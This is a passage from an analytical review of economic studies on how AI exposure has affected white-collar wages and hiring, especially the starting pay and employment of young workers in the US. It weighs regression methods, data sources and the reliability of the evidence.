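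The positive result could reflect a falling share of junior workers rather than raises. If juniors earn half as much as experienced staff and their share of an occupation falls from 20% to 19% over three years, average pay rises by about 0.2% a year. That is as large as the entire positive effect Davis found, and it would appear mainly in occupations where experience raises pay a lot. The same problem affects his figures for computer systems design. Employment there has fallen 5% since late 2022, while average weekly pay has risen 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. This pattern resembles what happened to accounting clerks, but it could also arise because firms have hired fewer juniors.

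*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) compares how people use AI with hourly wages in 415 occupations. It takes wages from a 2024 government survey and AI use from the Anthropic Economic Index, which separates handing a task to Claude (automating use) from working on it with Claude (augmenting use). After adjustment for education, industry, job content and other differences, wages were 2.3% lower in occupations with more automating use and 2.5% higher in those with more augmenting use. Wages were only 0.5% higher in occupations with more total use of both kinds.

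This is weak evidence that AI has changed anyone's pay. The study compares occupations at one point in time, and Anthropic published the usage data after the wage survey. University teachers and software developers, who rank high for augmenting use, were well paid long before ChatGPT. The size of the estimates is also hard to interpret. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns describe them as the effect of a 1% increase in exposure, which would implausibly mean that an occupation with 10% more automating use pays about 20% less. Occupations with a lot of one kind of use also tend to have a lot of the other, so their effects are difficult to separate.

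Automating a task with AI also doesn't necessarily mean losing expert work. An accountant who hands data entry to Claude counts as automating, but Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that this accountant's pay will rise, because the remaining tasks require more expertise.

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested the theory more directly. They compared job advertisements in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release, separating occupations in which AI could take over the less skilled tasks from those in which it could take over the specialised ones. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), wages rose in the first group and fell in the second. But *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the increase in the first group as slight, and Hosseini and Lichtinger write only that advertised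 wages in the second group did not rise.

The results for pay broadly fit Autor and Thompson's theory, but those for employment do not. The number of job advertisements fell by 6.1% in highly exposed occupations, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports that job loss was concentrated where AI lowered the expertise required, which is where the theory predicts more jobs. One possible reason is that AI has reduced demand by more than it has widened the pool of workers. With the numbers in the table above, employment falls whenever the pool grows by less than 5%. New entrants may also need years to retrain, whereas employers can stop advertising at once.

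### Which tasks are the expert ones?

Even if the theory is right, forecasting pay with it requires knowing which tasks AI will take over and whether they are the expert ones. The answer can differ between people with the same job title. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson use programming as an example. Senior engineers treat routine code as a chore, and AI gives them more time for design. For junior engineers, writing working code was the main skill employers paid for. Autor and Thompson therefore expect AI to raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay. They think it could also increase the number of entry-level jobs, because people without deep technical skills could do them.

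So far, employment of young workers has fallen in occupations where AI is used mostly to automate tasks. The theory may be wrong here because it assumes that the tasks AI doesn't take over stay in the same job. If AI writes the code and a junior engineer would only have to test it, the employer can give the testing to a senior engineer instead of hiring the junior. Occupational statistics may also miss some newcomers to an occupation, because they still count a marketing manager who builds an app with AI as a marketing manager.

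In law, AI's effect on pay depends as much on the rules about who may practise as on how difficult the work is. AI could let paralegals produce documents that used to need a lawyer's knowledge. But *AI and jobs* (2025) points out that regulation, including occupational licensing, also determines how much expertise a job requires. If only licensed lawyers may sign a document or appear in court, paralegals still can't do so with better software. Lawyers could then keep their high pay while firms hire fewer of them to draft and research. If regulators let paralegals do more, the same software would put more pressure on lawyers' pay.

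The effect on pay can reverse over time. In accounting, earlier software left clerks with complex reconciliations, and their pay rose. If AI takes over the reconciliations too, more people could qualify for the remaining work, and clerks could lose those pay gains. Autor and Thompson describe how the opposite could happen in warehouses. Computers removed much of the skilled work there, but robots may now take over the physical work, leaving fewer but more technical and better-paid jobs.

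Demirer and colleagues, cited in *AI Exposure Scores*, treat work as a sequence of steps, in which a firm's decision to automate one step also depends on the steps next to it. An accountant's check between two automated steps may disappear if AI can do all three, even when the check requires a lot of expertise. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that leading language models largely agreed on how much expertise each occupation requires today, but they warn that ratings of how AI will change those requirements are hard to validate.

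## Evidence that pay has fallen in occupations exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence that AI has lowered white-collar pay comes from Azar and colleagues, who published their latest results in August 2026. They found that in the US occupations most exposed to AI, the median pay of all workers, advertised pay and the pay of new hires had all fallen relative to the least exposed occupations. They detected no change in employment. A month earlier, two economists at the asset manager Apollo had reached a similar conclusion with less data. Both studies suggest that pay in exposed jobs has lagged, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and neither study measures employment precisely enough to show that AI has harmed workers more through lower pay than through lost jobs.

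### The pay of all workers and the pay of new hires

Azar and colleagues measured the pay of all workers using the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a federal survey of employers. They followed 431 occupations in 37 industries from 2018 to 2025, treating each combination of occupation and industry, such as accountants in insurance, as a separate unit. They kept only sectors with a lot of office work: information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative services.

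The data on new hires come from Revelio, a company that compiles online professional profiles and job postings. Its US records cover 148 million workers, and the version used runs to June 2026. The data are divided into about 1.7 million units, each an occupation in one firm and one metropolitan area, such as accountants at a particular bank in Chicago.

In both datasets, exposure is the 2023 task rating by Eloundou and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1. The regression for the federal data is, in words:

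log of real pay = usual level for that occupation and industry + change common to the industry that year + β × exposure + θ × suitability for remote work + error

Each year's β measures how pay in more exposed occupations has changed since 2022 compared with less exposed occupations in the same industry. The analysis of the Revelio data compares occupations in the same firm and year, after removing changes common to the metropolitan area. A firm-wide salary freeze therefore does not affect the estimate.

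The coefficient β gives the effect of moving from a score of 0 to a score of 1, a bigger difference than the one between most pairs of jobs. Azar and colleagues therefore compare an occupation at the 10th percentile of exposure with one at the 90th. Their published figures imply that these two scores are about 0.605 apart in the federal data. The coefficient for 2025 is −0.083, so:

change in pay = 100 × (e^(−0.083 × 0.605) − 1) = −4.9%

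In the Revelio data, the two exposure scores are only about 0.43 apart. The 2026 coefficient on starting pay is −0.266, which converts to −10.8% over that gap. The coefficient is more than three times the federal one, but the percentage is only about twice as large because exposure varies less across jobs in the Revelio sample. The table applies the same conversion to each year.

| Year | Median pay of all workers (OEWS) | Starting pay (Revelio) |
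|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −2.2% (not significant) | −3.9% |
| 2024 | −6.7% | −4.1% |
| 2025 | −4.9% | −7.7% |
| 2026 | no data yet | −10.8% |

Advertised pay was 8.7% lower in 2026 by the same comparison. If a starting salary would have reached $60,000 by keeping pace with the least exposed jobs, a 10.8% shortfall would leave it at about $53,500. All of these effects are relative, so slower raises could produce them without any pay cuts.

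Before 2022, pay in more and less exposed occupations moved together in both datasets, which supports the comparison. The growth in the Revelio estimates after 2024 also fits the gradual spread of AI at work. The fall in 2023 fits less well, because few employers had changed how they worked within a year of ChatGPT's release. Some employers may have lowered their offers because they expected AI to do more of the work soon, or something else may have reduced pay in these occupations that year.

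Starting pay fell most in the information sector, which includes software publishing, followed by finance and professional services. Azar and colleagues found no significant fall in administrative services, which include call centres and temporary-staffing agencies, even though customer service is one of the most exposed occupations. Starting pay fell about twice as much in firms with more than 250 employees as in those with fewer than 50.

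### Junior and senior positions

Revelio assigns each position a seniority level, so Azar and colleagues could estimate the effect on starting pay separately for junior, mid-level and senior jobs. By 2026, starting pay in the more exposed occupations was 7.5% lower for junior positions and 3.2% lower for mid-level ones. The estimate for senior positions was −1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5% to +1%. Starting pay for senior positions may therefore not have fallen at all, or it may have fallen as much as it did for mid-level ones.

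Many people over 40 hold junior positions, and their starting pay fell at least as much as that of juniors in their twenties. Older juniors may have fewer jobs to move to, but the data do not establish why they did worse. Among mid-level workers, starting pay fell mainly for those under 40. This overall pattern differs from that of job losses, which are concentrated among the young.

The estimates by seniority are hard to reconcile with the overall estimate. Junior positions make up about half of new positions in the sample, mid-level ones 31% and senior ones 19%. Weighted by those shares, the respective falls of 7.5%, 3.2% and 1.8% average about 5%, but the overall estimate is 10.8%. One possible reason is that exposed occupations shifted towards junior positions, which would make their average starting pay fall by more than pay at any one level. Azar and colleagues adjusted for workers'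 characteristics, which changed the result little, but they did not adjust for the seniority of the position. The separate regressions for each level also cover different sets of firms and exclude top executives, which could explain part of the difference.

An earlier version of the paper, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared whole firms instead of occupations. It ranked firms by how exposed their workforce was to AI in October 2022 and used the least exposed fifth as the comparison group. Relative to this group, starting pay fell 4.5% at the other firms and 7.7% at the most exposed fifth. Starting pay fell 6.3% for junior jobs and 5.9% for mid-level jobs, while senior pay held steady or rose.

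The same paper found that exposed firms had shifted hiring from junior to mid-level positions and that new hires at both levels had less education than before. Mid-level pay fell even though these jobs made up a larger share of new hires. The paper infers that the supply of people for mid-level jobs grew faster than demand, because firms promoted juniors sooner and juniors who could not find entry-level work applied for mid-level jobs. This resembles what happened to inventory clerks, whose pay fell as more people became able to do their job.

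The two versions use the same Revelio data and exposure ratings, so the first does not independently confirm the second. The comparison in the 2025 version is also weaker, because the least exposed firms employ many cooks, drivers and other manual workers whose pay could have risen for reasons unrelated to AI. The later version largely avoids this problem by comparing occupations within a firm, and it does not find that senior pay rose. The evidence that AI has raised senior pay is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it has held back junior pay.

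### How much the estimates depend on the method

Exposed occupations differ from others in many respects besides AI. To make the comparison fairer in the federal data, Azar and colleagues gave more weight to occupations whose exposure is unusual for jobs of their kind:

weight = how common the score is among all jobs / how common it is among similar jobs

If 10% of all jobs have a certain score but only 2% of jobs similar to this one do, the job gets a weight of 5. This weight is then multiplied by the number of people employed in the job in 2022.

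The result depends heavily on these weights. With them, the average coefficient for 2023 to 2025 is −0.078, or a 4.6% fall in pay. Without them, it is −0.021, or a fall of about 1.3% if the two percentiles stay the same distance apart. A different weighting formula gives a fall of about 6.8%, and broader occupational groups give about 2.5%. On a salary of $80,000, a fall of 1.3% to 6.8% is roughly $1,000 to $5,400 a year. Every version shows a fall, so the direction is more certain than the amount. In the Revelio data, counting every unit equally reduces the average fall in starting pay from 5.8% to about 2.5%.

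Another weakness is that much of Revelio's starting pay data comes from a model. Few people publish their salaries, so Revelio estimates starting pay from the job title, firm, location, seniority and the worker's time at the firm. It bases these estimates on job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a government household survey. If firms replace senior titles with junior ones, estimated starting pay will fall even if the pay for each title stays the same.

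Azar and colleagues test whether the pay model created the effect by using advertised pay, which Revelio records directly. The average coefficient is −0.105, compared with −0.140 for modelled starting pay, so the model cannot have created the whole effect. The test is imperfect because California and Washington began requiring most employers to state pay in advertisements in January 2023, which changed the mix of jobs with a published wage just as ChatGPT was spreading. Comparing jobs within the same firm reduces this problem, but employers may still have started to publish pay for some occupations sooner than for others.

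Another objection is that something other than AI lowered pay in exposed occupations after 2022. Many of these occupations are easy to do from home, and the market for remote jobs changed a lot after the pandemic. To account for this, Azar and colleagues measured how often employers had advertised each occupation as remote in 2021 and 2022, and allowed pay in remote-friendly occupations to change differently over time. The adjustment made little difference in the Revelio data, where the coefficient is −0.130 without it. In the federal data, it made the estimated fall slightly smaller.

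Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have reduced demand for particular occupations, such as software developers. To rule this out, the researchers compared detailed jobs that share a federal occupational code. One code for computer workers, for example, includes both web administrators and blockchain engineers, and firms employ these in different proportions. The strictest test removes every change specific to an occupation in a given firm or a given city, and its coefficient is −0.262, larger in magnitude than in the main analysis. This is strong evidence that a general slump in tech hiring does not explain the whole result. But most codes contain only one detailed job, so the test relies on a minority of occupations. It also depends on Revelio having sorted job titles correctly.

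Azar and colleagues also found that starting pay fell more than twice as much in units where at least one worker listed generative AI skills on their profile as in units where none did, as one would expect if AI caused the fall. Workers who listed these skills started on 8% to 9% more than colleagues in the same unit who did not. Learning to use AI may therefore raise a worker's pay relative to colleagues, even where it goes with lower pay for the group. However, people who list these skills may have been better paid anyway.

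### What "no detectable change" in employment means

The employment estimates are too imprecise to show that AI has lowered pay without reducing employment. In the federal data, the average coefficient for employment after ChatGPT is −0.188, with a standard error of 0.177. Converted in the same way as pay, this is a fall of about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 28% to a rise of 10%. The estimated fall in employment is more than twice as large as the estimated fall in pay, but it is not statistically significant because employment in an occupation and industry varies much more from year to year than pay does.

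Part of that fall may also be unrelated to AI. Between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, employment in exposed occupations dropped by about 13% relative to less exposed ones, although that estimate is only marginally significant.

In the Revelio data, Azar and colleagues found that workers in exposed jobs changed employers less often but became no more likely to leave and go more than 90 days without a new job. This is good evidence against mass layoffs in the sectors they studied, but it does not cover people whom firms never hired.

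### Apollo's eleven occupations

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used the same federal survey but measured exposure with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Slok is Apollo's chief economist, and Apollo published the paper partly for investors. They matched 321 of about 800 occupations to Anthropic's data and studied them from 2015 to 2025. Only 11 had an exposure score of at least 0.5, which the paper classed as high, including computer programmers, customer service representatives, data entry workers, and financial and investment analysts. They reported a negative effect of 6.7% on real wage growth after 2023, no detectable effect on employment, and a loss to workers of $28 billion a year.

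Edlich and Slok's regression estimates the level of real pay, not its annual growth. Its coefficient of −0.0667, which news reports gave as 6.7%, means that real pay in more exposed occupations averaged about 6.5% less in 2023 to 2025 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Axios wrote that real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower, which is close to correct, but only for growth over the whole period. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* reported that wages grew 6.7% more slowly. If both figures were read as annual rates and pay elsewhere grew 3% a year, pay in exposed occupations would fall 3.7% a year by Axios's wording and rise 2.8% by The Next Web's.

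Even that figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. When Edlich and Slok lowered the cutoff for high exposure to 0.4, the pay gap shrank to 1.9%. When they raised it to 0.6, the gap was 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. They describe their main result as lying between these two estimates, but at 6.7% it is far larger than either. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 removes four occupations from the exposed group: database architects, financial and investment analysts, software testers and statistical assistants. Those four could account for the difference only if their pay had fallen roughly 15% behind, but the paper's appendix shows that their real pay fell by an average of 2.8% between 2022 and 2024.

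A likely explanation is that the main regression used the exposure score itself instead of dividing occupations at 0.5. The paper describes a division at 0.5, but it also reports an estimate for blue-collar occupations, which a simple division could not have produced because none of them reaches 0.5. If the regression did use the score itself, 6.7% would be the pay gap between jobs scoring 0 and jobs scoring 1, but no occupation in the data scores above 0.75. The 11 exposed occupations average 0.63 and the others about 0.15, so pay in the exposed group would be only about 3% behind.

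In the appendix data, average real pay fell by 0.9% between 2022 and 2024 in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% in the other 310, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. But those averages count every occupation equally, and customer service representatives, whose real pay rose by 2.6%, make up nearly half of the workers in the exposed group. Weighted by employment, real pay in the exposed group rose by about 0.8%. Programmers did much worse than the typical exposed worker: their real pay fell by 6.1% and their employment by 17.2%.

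The breakdowns by type of worker are weaker still. The 24.3% fall for service workers received a lot of attention, but Edlich and Slok advise caution because it comes from only 239 observations. Each observation is one occupation in one year, so the sample covers about two dozen occupations. They mention childcare workers, waiters and police officers as examples of service jobs, but the only highly exposed service occupation in their data is medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes. The estimate is therefore almost no evidence about waiters' pay. Medical transcriptionists' real pay fell by 1.5% between 2022 and 2024.

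The paper also reports a 10.7% fall in pay for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and no significant effect for the highest-paid quarter. If this is right, AI is hurting clerical staff more than professionals, which would fit the large effect on junior pay in the Revelio data. But the paper's estimate for the second-lowest quarter, which The Next Web repeated as 5.4%, is not statistically significant. The estimates for the other quarters are each based on only a handful of exposed occupations.

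As in the study by Azar and colleagues, the employment result is imprecise. The best estimate is a fall of about 6%, almost the same as for pay, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 21% to a rise of 11%. Employment fell significantly in two subgroups, service occupations and the second-lowest pay quarter. Edlich and Slok nevertheless suggest that firms are capturing the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs. Their data do not cover firms' profits, and Slok concedes, according to The Next Web, that profit margins have not yet risen outside the largest technology companies.

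According to 凤凰网, Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute accepts that AI could reduce demand for some jobs and put pressure on pay, but considers Apollo's sample too small to be convincing. His point about cheaper software also applies here. If firms spend the savings in other departments and pay rises there, the gap widens even if programmers earn as much as before. The same report notes that the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could have slowed both pay and employment for programmers even without AI. Apollo's regression cannot remove this effect, because it adjusts only for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect every occupation in the same year. The comparisons within firms in the Revelio data handle this problem much better.

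The estimated fall in pay also depends on which exposure score is used. Slok himself wrote in Apollo's *Daily Spark* newsletter that five common scores disagree most about the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. When Azar and colleagues replaced the 2023 scores with Anthropic's usage data, the fall in starting pay remained statistically significant, but the coefficient shrank from −0.140 to −0.041.

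### Why the federal pay data are hard to compare over time

Both studies treat the OEWS as a series of annual snapshots, but each year's figures combine the latest six survey rounds, which span three years. Edlich and Slok call it an annual survey of 1.1 million establishments, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes three years to survey that many, as the dataset guide *OES/OEWS* notes. The bureau surveys a different part of the sample every six months. It designed the survey to compare occupations and places at one point in time, and it warns users that the data are less suitable for comparing one year with another. The economist Guy Berger discusses how to use these data properly in research on AI and wages in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026).

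ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, just after that month's survey round. On the survey's usual schedule, the figures for each year contain the following rounds:

| Published figures | Survey rounds included | Rounds after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | November 2019 to May 2022 | 0 of 6 |
| May 2023 | November 2020 to May 2023 | 1 of 6 |
| May 2024 | November 2021 to May 2024 | 3 of 6 |
| May 2025 | November 2022 to May 2025 | 5 of 6 |

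This can hide a real fall in pay. Suppose pay in an occupation dropped by 6% straight after ChatGPT's release and stayed there. If all rounds counted equally, the published figures would show a fall of about 1% in 2023, 3% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The bureau updates older answers for wage growth since it collected them, but it uses the average for broad groups of occupations, so a fall in one occupation would still appear late.

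Pooling can also make an old change look new. The 2022 figures include survey answers from the start of the pandemic, which the 2024 figures no longer include. In 2021 and 2022, employers short of staff gave unusually large raises to low-paid workers, many of them in jobs with little exposure to AI, such as cleaning. Some of those raises would reach the published figures only in 2023 or 2024 and would then look like a relative fall in office pay after ChatGPT's release. Comparing occupations within an industry does not solve this, because the administrative services sector includes cleaners and security guards as well as office staff.

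The federal estimates in the study by Azar and colleagues do not fit a lasting fall in pay. The 2024 estimate shows a pay gap of 6.7%, but half of the survey rounds behind it predated ChatGPT. If AI caused the whole gap, pay in the later rounds must have been about 13% lower, and the gap should have grown to about 11% in 2025. Instead, it shrank to 4.9%. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, but the yearly figures are not a reliable guide to when or how fast pay fell.

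Other changes complicate comparisons over a longer period. The bureau adopted new occupational codes during the years both studies cover, and it changed its estimation method with the 2021 figures. Azar and colleagues merged occupations and industries to make the codes consistent, but this doesn't address the pooling. Edlich and Slok's pay results are more vulnerable to these problems because they come entirely from the OEWS.

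The Revelio results avoid the pooling problem, since each advertisement and each new position has its own date. Advertised pay is therefore the best evidence that employers now offer less for exposed work than they otherwise would. Payroll records show little change in base pay, but government surveys of households and employers offer some support for a slowdown in pay growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) uses these surveys and finds that exposed workers' nominal wages grew faster than others' before large language models arrived, and that this lead shrank markedly afterwards, which is a milder result than an outright fall in pay.

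## Evidence that the loss has come through reduced hiring

ADP's payroll records show that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind because employers are hiring fewer of them, while base pay has barely changed. In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Federal records and data on firms that adopted AI also show a fall in junior hiring. It is less certain how much of the fall AI caused, and whether lost jobs have cost workers more than slower pay growth has.

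### Young and older workers on the payroll

ADP's clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues selected firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and counted their full-time staff under 70, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. They used the 2023 task ratings to divide occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. The 19% figure compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

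Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. Young workers did much worse. Their employment fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones, which produces the 19% gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10% even in the more exposed occupations.

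The next table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths, using firms with records back to 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Gap after adjusting for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
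| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the two figures for the youngest group are statistically significant, and the adjusted one only at the 10% level. The decline among the young extends beyond a few large occupations. Young workers' employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed fifth of occupations, but in only about 30% of the most exposed fifth.

In November 2022 the more exposed occupations employed 57% of the young workers in the sample. The 11% fall in those occupations alone would have reduced total employment of young workers by about 6%, but growth in other occupations offset most of this, so the total fell by only about 2%. Some people who would once have started in an exposed job have probably found other work, perhaps for less money, but the payroll data cannot show how many.

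### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment in an occupation can fall because fewer people join or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a firm's payroll included someone who had not been on it the month before, and a separation when someone disappeared from it. They divided each 12-month total by the number of workers at the start.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and all levels of exposure. Young workers' separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. If firms were replacing their junior staff with AI, it should have risen. The hiring rate fell more in the exposed occupations, which opened the employment gap. The researchers also checked whether more young workers were turning 26 or moving to less exposed occupations, but found little change in either.

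Separations include layoffs and resignations. People resign less when jobs are scarce, so total separations could fall even if layoffs rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Still, total separations fell, so they cannot explain why there are fewer young workers.

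A general hiring slowdown could also produce part of the gap, even without AI. Suppose that 25 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year and that nobody resigns. In warehouse work, 15 of their replacements might be colleagues who started younger and have just turned 22, so employers need to hire only 10. In accounting, where most people start after university, employers must hire all 25. If every employer cuts hiring by a fifth, the warehouse group shrinks by 2 and the accounting group by 5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where this difference in starting age matters less.

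### Where people use AI to automate tasks

Employment of young workers has fallen mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to compare occupations by automating use, augmenting use (which they call complementary) and total use together. Employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds for each additional standard deviation of automating use, and about 4 points lower among 26- to 30-year-olds. The difference was under 2 points among workers over 30. More recent usage data gave similar results.

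Complementary use, where AI helps people do their jobs, had no significant relation to young workers' employment, but was associated with about 2 points more employment growth among workers in their forties. Such use may therefore have protected young workers from losses without creating many openings for them.

Junior hiring fell mainly where people use Claude to automate tasks, which is the study's best evidence that AI is at least partly responsible. Higher interest rates or remote work might also reduce junior hiring, but there is no obvious reason they would do so mainly in those jobs. The decline also varied with AI use across states. In the states with the heaviest use of Claude, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and the smallest falls were in the states with the lightest use. However, both patterns are correlations, and ADP removes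 firms' names from the data, so the researchers could not check whether the firms that cut junior hiring were the ones that had adopted AI.

### What happened to pay

Average inflation-adjusted base pay followed a similar path in occupations more and less exposed to AI at every age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at job-stayers and new hires, so that changes in the mix of workers would not distort the comparison.

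Job-stayers' real pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations, for both young and older workers. Starting pay had no clear relation to exposure among young hires, and it rose slightly faster in exposed occupations among older hires. The researchers conclude that employers have adjusted through employment rather than base pay, since the pay differences are small next to an employment gap of roughly 20 percentage points.

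For the individual worker, losing a job is far worse than getting a slightly smaller raise. But slow pay growth affects many more people, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Suppose an exposed occupation would normally have 100 young workers who earn $60,000 and 900 older ones who earn $90,000. If reduced hiring means there are 19 fewer young workers, the wage bill shrinks by $1.14 million. It shrinks by about the same amount if the 900 older workers earn 1.4% less than they otherwise would. The paper does not quantify the shortfall in job-stayers' pay, but its charts cover a range of about six percentage points for all groups, so a gap of 1% or 2% is possible. The payroll data therefore show that employment has suffered more than pay in percentage terms among young workers, but not that white-collar workers as a whole have lost more money through missing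 jobs than through slower raises.

The pay results are also incomplete, because ADP's measure of base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. Base pay may have stayed flat because wages are slow to adjust, or because AI raised the expertise required in some jobs and lowered it in others, so that the effects on pay cancelled out.

The finding on new hires conflicts with the 10.8% relative fall in starting pay that Azar and colleagues reported. ADP records what firms pay, whereas much of Revelio's data on starting pay comes from a model. Firm size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because ADP's sample leans towards large firms, where Azar and colleagues found the biggest falls. A change in who gets hired might explain some of it. If employers hire only the strongest graduates but offer the usual salary, average starting pay stays the same even though a graduate of a given ability now earns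 less. This may have happened with young software developers, whose base pay grew faster than that of older developers for a while. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this could be because firms mainly stopped hiring lower-paid engineers.

### Education, earlier trends and other surveys

Adjusting for education reduces the employment gap for the youngest workers from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points. Among firms with records only from 2021, the gap falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is not statistically significant. The adjustment is hard to interpret because education and AI exposure are so closely linked. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% college graduates. If the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the lower estimate is more accurate. If AI hurts graduates because it replaces knowledge that people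 learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. A slump in graduate jobs can't be the whole explanation, because they found that exposed jobs also declined among occupations with few graduates.

Young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did well early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 their relative position was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic boom by about November 2022. The other 17 came over the more than three years since then and took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position. A return to normal after the pandemic can't explain those 17 points, though a longer-running decline in these occupations could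 explain some of them.

Government survey data show a much smaller gap than the ADP data. In the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey, employment of young workers from 2022 to 2024 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, and the confidence interval includes zero. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points. Limiting the ACS to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, made almost no difference.

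The two sources give similar results for the industries that employ most office workers. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 points in the ACS. The sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where the ACS shows young workers' employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of this. The 19% figure therefore does not represent young workers in the whole economy well, but the evidence for a large gap in typical office industries is stronger than the overall ACS comparison suggests.

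Comparisons within firms, which gave the main result in the study's first version in August 2025, are less stable. With the same rules for choosing firms, the estimated fall in the most exposed fifth has shrunk from about 11% to 5% and is no longer statistically significant, partly because the researchers improved how they match jobs to occupations. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth is still about 12%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledged in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

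### Federal records of hires and departures

The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators cover most private employers, including those that don't use ADP. They report employment, hires, separations and earnings by age and industry, but not by occupation, so a bank's cleaners count as exposed to AI along with its analysts.

In *You're (not) Hired*, Lee Tucker (2026) studied 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI. Hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, and employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, mainly because of the lower hiring. Young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly than in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it measures hires against current employment. A firm that used to hire 40 people a year for a young workforce of 100 has the same hiring rate if it now hires 34 for a workforce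 of 85.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extended the analysis to the end of 2025 and added a comparison with two earlier recessions. They measured how employment of 22- to 24-year-olds changed in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same difference for 35- to 44-year-olds. Their estimates cover 21 states, and the table converts them to percentages.

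| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative loss for young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

Young workers in these industries suffered almost the same relative loss in both earlier recessions, long before generative AI, so a large gap does not prove that AI is responsible. The recent fall is unusual because there was no recession and employment of older workers in exposed industries did not fall. It was also larger than in nearly all the periods without a recession that Meng and Chen examined. But when they compared exposed industries only with others in the same broad sector, a gap of this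 size could have arisen by chance. The cause may therefore be something affecting sectors such as finance or information rather than AI exposure.

Hiring explained about a fifth of the net loss when every hire and departure was counted, and about three fifths when only hires still employed at the end of the quarter were counted. The difference comes from very short jobs, so the lower figure is weaker evidence against the finding that hiring explains the gap than it first seems. If a firm hires ten people and four leave within the quarter, both methods give a net gain of six, but the first records ten hires and four departures, while the second records six hires and no departures.

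These shares also depend on the comparison with older workers. Among young workers alone, job departures had fallen about 15% in exposed industries relative to others by early 2025, and lasting hires had fallen about 18%. This supports the payroll finding that young workers did not start leaving exposed jobs in greater numbers. Neither source can distinguish people looking for their first job from young workers changing jobs.

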